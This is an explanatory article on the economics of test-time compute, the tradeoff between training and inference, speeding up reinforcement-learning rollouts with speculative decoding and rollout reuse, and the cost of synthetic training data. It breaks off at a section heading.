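Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. The model can reason for longer, checking its steps and trying another approach when one fails. It can make many separate attempts and have a checker pick a good one. Several copies can also work as a team of agents, dividing up a task and criticizing each other's work.

Long reasoning takes time as well as money. A million tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens per second takes five and a half hours, and splitting the model across more chips stops increasing the speed after a point. A technique that triples the speed cuts the wait to under two hours, which even the richest developer may not have been able to buy before.

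Separate attempts can run at the same time, so someone with their own hardware can batch them and get more tokens from the same machine.

Agents in a team also use compute to read each other's work. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) counts the same amount of arithmetic for each token an agent reads as for each token it writes. If four agents each write 10,000 tokens and then read what the other three wrote, the team writes 40,000 tokens and reads 120,000. By that count, the reading takes three times as much arithmetic as the writing, but it probably takes much less time because it happens in prefill.

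### Ten attempts and twenty

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. Halving the price per token doubles the number of attempts a fixed budget covers, so the same model's chance of success rises from 65% to 88%.

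Even a buyer with unlimited money has a reason to stop buying attempts, which weakens the rich buyer's reply here. Suppose a solution is worth $20, attempts cost $1 each, and the buyer has to order them all in advance. The eighth attempt adds less than $1 of expected value, so the buyer orders seven, for a 52% chance of success. If attempts cost 50 cents each, the buyer orders fourteen, for a 77% chance.

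The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will probably fail again for the same reason. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success on half the problems in a set and no chance on the other half. The average success rate is still 10%, but ten attempts per problem solve only 45% of the set, and twenty solve 49%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by modeling how difficulty varies between questions instead of putting the average success rate into the formula.

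The formula also assumes a checker that can recognize a correct answer. Tests can check computer programs, and proof software can check each step of a formal proof, but most work has no such check. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that drawing more samples kept producing correct solutions to more problems, but the usual selection methods failed to pick those solutions out. On math word problems, a large increase in samples raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%, when the method was to choose the most common answer or use a scoring model.

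If a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, repeated attempts can raise accuracy only so far. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right 10% of the time, then out of every 100 attempts, 10 correct answers and about 4.5 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right only 69% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but an accepted answer is still right only 69% of the time. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that weaker models also produced more false positives on two coding benchmarks with incomplete tests. They conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they counted the harm from false positives, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

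### What larger budgets have achieved

Measurements from 2026 show that more inference compute brings large gains on some tasks and none on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget, in tokens | Average gain |
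|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points |

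The two software benchmarks already had generous budgets, so they had less to gain from larger ones. HealthBench had a smaller budget, but its curve was still flat. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each submission was right and 8.3 when they didn't. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as a success if any submission in it was correct, which makes long runs look better because it assumes that somebody could pick out the right answer.

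*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a larger effect in cybersecurity. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly two hours to fourteen. If tokens cost one-twentieth as much, the same increase would require no extra spending.

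Part of this is that bigger jobs take more work. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from the case in which extra tokens make a model better at a task of fixed size. The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to give an agent a week-long job, since cheaper tokens make the job affordable either way.

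New models made a bigger difference than extra tokens in another AISI test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Test-time compute has also contributed to original research. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. METR notes that OpenAI reported how the model's probability of solving the problem varied with test-time compute. Cheaper tokens make such a result more likely on a fixed budget.

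Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump on three of four measures and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers started using more inference and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the trend can't show how much of the progress came from each.

### How much training can inference replace?

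In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson published the best-known early estimates of the tradeoff between training and inference compute in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*.

| Kind of task | Extra inference, in orders of magnitude | Training saved, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 | about 1 |
| Tasks that break into steps | 2–3 | about 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

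They had seen the last case only in coding and formal mathematics. These figures predate reasoning models, but newer figures are similar. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on a set of hard science questions, while those trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough because the models in the two groups may differ in more than training compute.

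*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, turns the trade into a formula:

effective training = actual training × (increase in inference)^(1/m)

Here m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference computation that replace one order of magnitude of training computation. If m is 2, using 100 times as much inference computation makes a model perform as if its training had used ten times as much computation. *GATE* takes its range for m (1 to 2) from Villalobos and Atkinson, so that range isn't independent evidence.

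By the same formula, if inference becomes ten times cheaper and a user spends the whole saving on longer answers, the effect is like multiplying the training compute by about 3 if m is 2, or by about 7 if m is 1.2. So inference-side savings can substitute for smaller training-side savings, as long as the task still benefits from more tokens.

Extra inference may replace an even larger amount of reinforcement learning. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI governance, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on limited data. It also disputes Ord's conclusion that the extra inference is a lasting burden, arguing that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

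### Where extra inference stops helping

Developers can trade training compute for inference compute only within a limited range. According to *GATE*, most single techniques can shift one or two orders of magnitude between the two, and combinations rarely shift more than a few. Beyond that, a developer has to train a bigger model. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, an even chance of success takes about 693,000 attempts. Someone who can afford 100 attempts could still afford only 1,000 after a tenfold price cut.

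The gains from longer reasoning also level off. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy rose with inference compute and then flattened, sooner on school math than on competition math. Ruiloba Portilla found the same pattern in models from every period since 2024, although newer models could use more tokens before their accuracy flattened. Models with more training also scored higher at every token budget.

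Difficult tasks tend to favor the better-trained model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, but used about nine times as much computation to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, the smaller one gained more per token, perhaps because it could already do most of those tasks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that, in a simplified theoretical setting, extra inference beats extra training when the judge that selects answers is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

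Forecasts, for example, can't be checked immediately. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT 5.5 predicted world events more accurately at higher reasoning settings, but the highest setting was no better than the one below it. Villalobos and Atkinson also exclude tasks that need specific facts. A model that never learned the date of a treaty can't work it out by thinking for longer, though it could look it up with a search tool.

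### Training a smaller model for longer

Developers can also make the opposite trade, spending more on training so that each answer costs less. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A smaller model trained on much more text can match the loss of a larger model trained by this rule. Researchers call the smaller model over-trained, although the extra training is deliberate.

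Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 890 per parameter. These are 14 and 44 times the Chinchilla ratio. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the Chinchilla recommendation is halving about every 15 months.

How far to over-train a model depends on how many tokens it will generate. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that over-training can cut the computation per token about fivefold if the developer uses about 16 times as much computation for training. The next table applies those ratios to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

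| | Larger model | Over-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 14 billion |
| Training | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Running, per token | 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP |

The over-trained model saves computation overall only after about 78 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's service freshly processed or generated 434 billion tokens on the one day in 2025 for which it published figures, and at that rate it would reach the total in six months. A hospital using a million tokens a day would need over 200,000 years. This is an extreme case, and a less over-trained model saves computation much sooner, but a developer with little traffic still has less reason to train one. The hospital can still download a small model that someone else over-trained.

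Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a general rule for reaching a given performance with the least total compute. If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten, a developer should split compute equally between the two. If only about three times as much training compute brings the same saving, two-thirds of the total should go to training.

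Planning to sample a model many times also favors training a small one. Roberts and colleagues compared models trained with the same compute and gave each the same compute for answering. A 37-million-parameter model got 27 attempts, while a 455-million-parameter one got about two. On a test of completing passages, the small model found the right word 49.9% of the time and the larger one 27.3%. Over-trained models won on all eight tasks. But every model had fewer than a billion parameters, some scores were below 2%, and one correct attempt counted as a success, which again assumes a perfect checker.

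Inference-side techniques weaken the reason to over-train. If a new method halves the cost of running both models in the table, the over-trained one must process twice as many tokens before its inference savings cover its extra training cost. A developer might then choose a larger model that was previously too expensive to serve. Cheaper inference can therefore change the next model's capabilities before anyone uses that inference to generate training data.

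### Who can buy what

Whether a price cut helps a small user or a large one depends on the difficulty of the task. The next table shows the effect of halving the price of an attempt, again assuming independent attempts and a perfect checker.

| Success rate per attempt | Budget | Chance of success at $1 per attempt | Chance of success at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | 65% | 88% |
| 10% | $1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
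| 0.1% | $10 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 63% | 86% |

The large user could already solve the easier problem, so it gains nothing there, while the small user gains a lot. On the harder problem, the large user gains 23 percentage points and the small user gains one.

Many real curves lie between these cases. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. On such a curve, halving the price raises every buyer's success rate by the same number of points, so the richer buyer stays just as far ahead. In a related point about their convergence argument, Gundlach and colleagues expect inference to run into the same diminishing returns as training if it only multiplies training's effect, so heavy use of inference wouldn't keep the leaders ahead forever.

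Some of AISI's tasks took up to 50 million tokens. That many tokens would cost $9 at DeepInfra's price for DeepSeek V4 Flash output (18 cents per million), and around $600 at the average rate implied by the earlier estimate for Claude Fable 5 (about $12 per million). A small user can afford many long attempts with an open model, but perhaps only one with a frontier model. On the hardest tasks, however, the open model may fail no matter how many attempts it gets.

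Frontier developers can also run their models in ways they don't offer to everyone. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell versions that use little inference per answer, while keeping more capable and more expensive ones for internal use or a few customers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that the best-performing system could use many orders of magnitude more inference than weaker ones, so its developer could run fewer copies at once. Cheaper inference would let that developer run more copies or use more inference for each one, and would later let people with smaller budgets get the same results.

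## How does faster generation speed up reinforcement learning?

Faster generation speeds up reinforcement learning because generating rollouts usually takes more than half of each training step. In several training runs, speculative decoding has cut the total time by a quarter or more. The developer gets an equally good model for less chip time, so a technique invented for serving customers also makes training more efficient.

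### One training step

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four phases. First, the model generates rollouts, which are attempts at problems. It might attempt 128 math problems 16 times each, for 2,048 rollouts. Second, a program or another model scores the attempts. Third, the training software uses the scores to update the weights. Finally, the system copies the new weights to the chips that generate text, and the next step begins.

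Many developers use an update method called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score for the problem) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

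If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For a problem the model solves in 90% of attempts, this happens 43% of the time. A developer can therefore save time by generating fewer rollouts, as well as by generating them faster. GRESO, one method in the survey, skips problems that are likely to be useless based on their history. It cut the number of rollouts by up to 70% with no loss of quality.

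A developer can collect pre-training text in advance, but rollouts should come from the current model, so the developer needs to generate new rollouts after each update to the weights.

### How much of a step is generation?

Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and, for very long answers, over 90% of the time in a training step. In their own tests, generation took 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning. The share also depends on model size, the number of attempts per problem and how long scoring takes. For example, running a program's test suite takes longer than comparing a number with the right answer.

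The share limits how much faster generation can help, because the rest of the step takes as long as before:

| Share of the step spent on generation | Step speedup if generation is twice as fast | Step speedup if generation takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| 58% | 1.41 | 2.38 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 10 |

A developer training a model to reason at length therefore gains much more from the same technique than one training it to give short answers.

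### Speculative decoding in a training run

Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, added speculative decoding to NeMo RL, an open-source training framework. They used 32 NVIDIA GB200 chips to train two 8-billion-parameter models on math problems: Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length, and its base version, which had only been pre-trained. An EAGLE-3 drafter predicted three tokens at a time.

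| Phase | Base model, ordinary → speculative | Reasoning model, ordinary → speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 2.1 → 2.3 s | 2.4 → 1.8 s |
| Generation | 100.0 → 56.6 s | 133.6 → 87.0 s |
| Recomputing token probabilities | 17.8 → 18.1 s | 17.9 → 18.1 s |
| Updating the weights | 31.3 → 30.5 s | 31.4 → 30.5 s |
| Whole step | 151.2 → 107.5 s | 185.3 → 137.4 s |

With speculation, generation was 1.8 times as fast for the base model and 1.5 times as fast for the reasoning model, but whole training steps were only 1.41 and 1.35 times as fast. During training, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from about 3% to 33% for the base model and from about 60% to 70% for the reasoning model. The accuracy curves were almost the same with and without speculation, as expected when the output distribution doesn't change.

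The speedup has a simple upper bound. If R is the share of the step spent on generation and α is the average number of tokens produced per pass, then:

step speedup ≤ 1 ÷ (R ÷ α + 1 − R)

For the base model, generation took 100.0 of the step's 151.2 seconds, so R was 0.66, and α was 3.32. If a pass that checks a draft took no longer than an ordinary one, generation would take 100 ÷ 3.32, or about 30 seconds. The other phases take 51 seconds, so the step would take 81 seconds, a speedup of 1.86. The measured speedup was only 1.41 because generation took 57 seconds. It took longer than calculated because drafting takes time, checking several tokens takes longer than producing one when the batch is large, and speculation doesn't speed up prefill. For the reasoning model, the same calculation gives a maximum speedup of 1.85, but the measured speedup was 1.35.

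Longer drafts made things worse, even though the model accepted more tokens per pass:

| Tokens drafted | Generation speedup, base model | Generation speedup, reasoning model | Tokens per pass, base model | Tokens per pass, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 3.32 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 0.84 | 4.35 | 3.23 |
| 7 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 5.06 | 3.48 |

Drafting by text lookup also failed to speed up generation, which took 40% longer for the base model and nearly twice as long for the reasoning model. The same method had sped up Qwen3-8B's long reasoning in the serving tests by Liu, Yu and colleagues. Iso and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the overhead of checking the drafts. A developer who chose a drafter by its acceptance rate alone could easily slow down a training run.

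They also used a simulator to estimate the effect on a much larger model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. In the most favorable case, with 2,048 chips, generation was about 3.5 times as fast and training as a whole about 2.5 times. These projections are probably optimistic, because for the 8-billion-parameter model the same simulator gave generation speedups of about 2.8 to 3.2, compared with the measured 1.5 to 1.8. Part of the difference is that the simulation assumed four tokens per pass, while the measured runs averaged about 2.8 and 3.3.

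Reports on larger models give smaller speedups. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that generation was 1.46 times as fast when a 550-billion-parameter model used its built-in multi-token prediction to draft five tokens, which was faster than drafting three or seven. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, gives a speedup of about 2 for generation and 1.7 for the whole training process, which implies that generation had taken about 82% of the training time before the speedup.

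### Waiting for the slowest rollout

A server with many customers can start a new request whenever another one ends. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update can't begin until the whole batch is finished, so no new requests replace the ones that finish early.

Suppose a chip generates 64 rollouts at 50 tokens per second each. Sixty-three of them are 2,000 tokens long and finish in 40 seconds. The last is 20,000 tokens long and takes 400 seconds, so for 90% of the time the chip is generating only that rollout. If speculative decoding doubles the speed of the last rollout after the others have finished, generation takes 220 seconds instead of 400.

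Speculation can therefore help a training run whose batches are at first too large to benefit from it. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues found that about half of all chip time was spent waiting for the slowest worker. Doubling the number of chips made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, because the tokens of a long answer still have to be generated one after another. The slowest rollouts also mattered most in the 550-billion-parameter run in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, where they accounted for most of the time saved.

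Ordinary speculation still works poorly at the start of each step, while the batch is full. Cheng and colleagues put the drafter on separate chips, where it keeps guessing while the full model checks earlier guesses. This wastes more drafted tokens, but the chips that do the checking no longer wait for drafts. Later, when some workers have finished, their chips run other drafters on the remaining rollouts, and each rollout ends when the copy using the fastest drafter finishes. Generation was 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast on average as with common training systems, and training as a whole was 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast.

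A developer can also reduce the waiting by grouping rollouts of similar length, or by pausing long ones and finishing them in a later step. If this scheduling has already removed most of the waiting, speculative decoding can save little more, so multiplying the speedups from separate papers would overstate the combined gain.

### Keeping the drafter up to date

A company that serves a finished model can train a drafter for it once. During reinforcement learning, the model changes at every step, so a drafter trained to imitate an earlier version may predict the new version's tokens less accurately.

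A drafter's initial training seems to matter more than updating it during the run. Iso and colleagues compared a drafter trained on general chat with one trained on the model's own answers to the training problems. For the reasoning model, the chat drafter sped up generation by a factor of 1.19, and the other drafter by 1.53. Updating the chat drafter during the run raised its speedup to 1.26, while updating the better drafter made no difference. The runs used small models and only math problems, so a longer run on more varied tasks might change a model enough to make updates worthwhile.

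A suitable drafter may not exist for the model a developer wants to train. *EfficientRollout* (2026) points out that training a drafter can take a separate stage or several passes through the training problems before the drafter speeds up generation. *GrowMTP* (2026) avoids the separate stage by starting with a random drafter and training it in the same run as the model. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) fits drafter training into large runs that spread the model over many chips.

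*EfficientRollout* uses a quantized copy of the current model as the drafter, so each update to the model also produces a new drafter with no extra training. The full-precision model still checks every token, so the copy's rounding errors don't affect the rollouts.

### Drafts from earlier rollouts

Training runs often repeat the same problems, so a model's earlier answers can serve as drafts. The systems SPEC-RL and DAS use these drafts in different ways.

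*SPEC-RL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stores the model's last answer to each problem. When the problem comes up again, the current model checks the whole old answer in one pass, keeps everything before the first rejected token, and generates the rest. In the paper's experiments, the word overlap between consecutive answers to the same problem was about 50% early in training and 70% later.

The exact rule from speculative decoding accepts a token 60% of the time if its probability was 0.5 under the old model and is 0.3 under the new one. SPEC-RL can multiply that chance by a constant, up to 100%. With a constant of 1.65, it accepts the same token 99% of the time.

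The next table shows the effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 30.4 before reinforcement learning.

| Acceptance rule | Tokens generated | Generation speedup | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 555 million | 1.00 | 46.7 |
| Exact rule | 419 million | 1.22 | 46.6 |
| Chance multiplied by 1.65 | 183 million | 2.29 | 48.0 |
| Chance multiplied by 2.72 | 123 million | 2.91 | 45.4 |
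| Chance multiplied by 7.39 | 114 million | 3.05 | 41.5 |
| Accept every old token | 40 million | 14.86 | 40.1 |

The advertised speedup of two to three times therefore depends on relaxing the rule. Some of the text then comes from the old model's distribution, and too much of this text harms learning, because a model that sees only its old answers stops exploring. The small rise in the score at 1.65 may be chance, but across nine combinations of models and training methods, the average speedup was 2.31 times, with little change in average scores.

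Shao, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) introduce DAS in *Beat the Long Tail* and criticize SPEC-RL for changing the output distribution. For each problem, DAS keeps an index of recent rollouts. While the model writes, DAS looks for the longest earlier passage that matches the latest text and proposes the tokens that followed it. The model checks these drafts under the exact rule. After a rejection, DAS can find another match and keep drafting, while SPEC-RL can't use anything after the first rejected token.

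DAS also drafts more for problems that have produced long answers and skips drafting for problems expected to produce short ones. In one test, this made generation up to 15% faster than drafting as much as possible for every problem.

DAS cut generation time by more than 50% on math problems with a 7-billion-parameter model and by about 25% on programming tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. The models' scores during training closely matched those of ordinary runs. DAS looks like the better choice for a developer that wants to leave the learning process unchanged, but these papers don't compare DAS and SPEC-RL on the same task, and SPEC-RL's tests used much shorter answers.

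Both systems depend on repeating the same problems many times during training. The math test for DAS used 1,209 problems, and SPEC-RL went through its 6,144 problems every six steps. Cheng and colleagues report that large training runs typically use each problem only once or twice, which leaves few old answers to reuse. Reusing rollouts may therefore suit a university lab with few problems better than a frontier developer with a steady supply of new ones.

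### When faster rollouts distort learning

A faster step helps less if the model learns less from it. Gholipour and colleagues therefore define efficiency by the resources needed to reach a given quality. If a method doubles the number of steps per hour but the model needs 1.5 times as many steps, training is only 1.33 times as fast. Of the 80 methods they compare, only 12 have reported gains in both generation speed and the amount of generation needed.

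Many developers now use asynchronous training, in which some chips update the model while others generate the next batch of rollouts with slightly older weights. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on another NVIDIA model, the rollouts are one step behind, and a single rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

Rollouts from an older version of the model are a biased sample of what the current model would do, so the update has to correct for the difference. The usual correction is to weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. The more the two versions differ, the more these weights vary and the noisier the update becomes, so most systems limit how old rollouts can be.

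Speculative decoding also saves less time when training is asynchronous, because much of the generation already happens during the update. When Iso and colleagues combined the two on 64 chips, speculative decoding reduced the time training spent waiting for rollouts from 10.4 seconds per step to 0.6. Steps became 1.24 times as fast, compared with 1.35 times when generation and updates ran one after another.

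Low precision causes a similar problem. Generating rollouts with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers is faster, but the quantized model assigns slightly different probabilities to tokens than the model the developer is training. The probabilities can differ even at the same precision, because the generation and training software do the arithmetic differently. Researchers call this difference rollout–training mismatch. It is tiny for each token but compounds over a long answer. If one program consistently gives each token a probability 0.1% higher than the other does, its probability for a 1,000-token answer is 2.7 times as high.

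A developer can correct for this mismatch with the same kind of weights, or apply the same rounding during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the second approach. DeepSeek stores the model's experts in 4 bits and simulates that rounding in training. Rollouts then use real 4-bit weights, as the finished model does when it serves customers. Using 4-bit weights makes rollouts faster and the finished model cheap to run.

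Speculative decoding avoids most of these difficulties because the current model verifies every token. Numerical differences between the generation and training software remain, but speculative decoding adds no deliberate distortion.

### Rollouts from scattered machines

Generating rollouts requires much less communication than updating a model. Chips that share an update have to exchange data constantly over fast links, while machines generating rollouts can each run their own copy of the model and send back only the text and scores. If a machine fails, the developer loses its unfinished rollouts but not the whole step.

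*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with help from volunteers around the world. A central group of trusted chips updated the model. Relay servers passed the new weights to the volunteers' machines, which generated rollouts at their own pace and could join or leave at any time.

The developer has to check the volunteers' work, since they might run a model that needs less compute or stop answers early to collect more credit. Each volunteer's machine records a short fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted machine reads the finished answer, recomputes the states and compares them with the fingerprints. It processes the whole answer in parallel, like a prompt, so checking can be up to 100 times as fast as generating. Recording the fingerprints slows generation by only about 1%. The system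 also assigns the problems, so volunteers can't choose only the easy ones.

Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer graphics cards can do this work, but the requirements are high for a home user. The model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a volunteer would need at least three 24-gigabyte cards. Quantization would normally reduce the memory needed, but the fingerprint check is designed to catch quantized copies. Each new version of the weights would also take about eight and a half minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

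Gholipour and colleagues later described a system, AReaL-DTE, that could shorten the download by sending only the weights that have changed, which are under 2% of the total in each step. Between separate clusters, it made the transfer almost 20 times as fast. With the same speedup, the volunteer's download would take about 26 seconds.

INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, an existing open reasoning model, so the method works at a useful scale. But volunteers can take over only generation. The project still needed its own cluster to update the weights, and another developer had already paid for the pre-training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a later version of the project's training framework, which uses continuous batching and updates the weights while rollouts are still in progress.

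Scattered or temporary machines can also save money for a developer that doesn't rely on volunteers. RLBoost, another system in the survey, rents cheap chips that the owner can take back at any time. It uses them only for rollouts and processes 1.5 to 2 times as much work. Other systems run rollouts on older chips with good memory bandwidth and updates on the chips with the most arithmetic capacity. A university with mixed hardware could benefit from this more than a company whose chips are all the same.

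### Who gains?

Open-source software makes many of these techniques available to smaller developers. SPEC-RL's experiments ran on eight H100s, and DAS used between 8 and 48. The survey also covers DeepScaleR, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short answers first and raised the length limit later. Training took about 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 had it allowed long answers from the start. On eight A100s, the shorter run would take about 20 days and the longer one about a year.

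The largest runs save the most money. A step that is 1.41 times as fast takes 29% less time, so a lab spending $10,000 on reinforcement learning would save $2,900, and a frontier developer spending $100 million would save $29 million.

The largest developers might also save a larger share. In simulations by Iso and colleagues, speculation generally helped the 235-billion-parameter model more when it ran on more chips, because each copy of the model then handled fewer rollouts. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about the same at every scale. Developers whose models write very long answers also have more to save, because they spend more of each step on generation.

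But large runs have problems that small ones mostly avoid. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a training system with over 3,000 chips in which software for generating text caused 56% of the software failures. Preparing the system's software could take 39 minutes until engineers cut the time to 24 seconds by storing the results of earlier preparations. Keeping closely linked chips within one rack also raised throughput by 20%. A frontier developer can justify hiring people for this work because each improvement saves so much chip time, while a lab with eight chips has less need for such staff.

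Most of the public evidence about large runs comes from companies that release their models. Iso and colleagues cite reports from DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Kimi, Z.ai and NVIDIA to show that developers combine several of these methods. None of these reports comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The largest developers may therefore already use some of the techniques described here routinely, in which case publishing them mainly helps other developers catch up.

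## Who gains when cheaper inference produces training data?

Cheaper inference lets smaller developers generate much of their own training data, because a small open-weight model can rewrite web text about as usefully as a large one. Frontier developers have the advantage in data that takes a strong model to produce, such as solutions to hard problems. In both cases, cheaper inference also makes training cheaper, as long as the new text improves the model enough to justify the expense of generating it.

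### How developers make synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written. Its cost depends on how much of the output the developer keeps:

tokens generated per token kept = 1 ÷ share kept

For pre-training, developers often use *rephrasing*, in which a model rewrites existing web pages in formats such as tutorials or question-and-answer lists. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens made this way. The reported chip time is just enough to generate the finished dataset once, so the researchers apparently generated about one token for each token they kept.

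A developer can also have a model attempt problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check, such as a program's tests. The developer generates four tokens for each one it keeps if a quarter of the attempts pass, and fifty if 2% pass. A rollout is mainly useful for training the model that generated it, but a developer can train many later models on the same verified solutions.

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's answers. A developer that trusts the teacher has to generate little more than one token for each token it keeps, but checking the answers raises that number. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, used answers from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for nearly all of SmolLM3's post-training. With an open-weight teacher, the student can also learn from the probabilities of all the possible next tokens, which contain more information than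 the chosen token alone.

### What a trillion tokens cost

An earlier rephrased dataset, REWIRE, used Llama 3.3 70B as its generator. Niklaus and colleagues estimate that the model produced about 1.1 million tokens per H100-hour. At $2.74 an hour, that costs $2.49 per million tokens. Their own generator had 1.7 billion parameters and produced 33.1 million tokens per H100-hour, at about eight cents per million.

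The next table shows the cost of a trillion kept tokens at these prices. The shares kept are assumptions, and the last two rows are also based on the assumption that the 70-billion-parameter model writes solutions as fast as it rewrites web pages.

| Data | Share kept | Tokens generated | Cost | Cost if inference is three times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased text, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 90% | 1.1 trillion | $92,000 | $31,000 |
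| Rephrased text, 70-billion-parameter model | 90% | 1.1 trillion | $2.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Verified solutions, 70-billion-parameter model | 25% | 4 trillion | $10 million | $3.3 million |
| Verified solutions to harder problems, same model | 2% | 50 trillion | $125 million | $42 million |

These costs exclude checking the data, which faster generation doesn't speed up. A developer could also spend the saving on better data. With the $10 million in the third row, it could generate 12 trillion tokens instead of four trillion and keep the best twelfth instead of the best quarter.

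Generating training data can fill large batches without any customers, so a university lab can do it efficiently too. Rewriting existing text also suits speculative decoding that drafts tokens by looking them up in the source text. Niklaus and colleagues used a form of speculative decoding to reach their speed.

### How much does synthetic data improve training?

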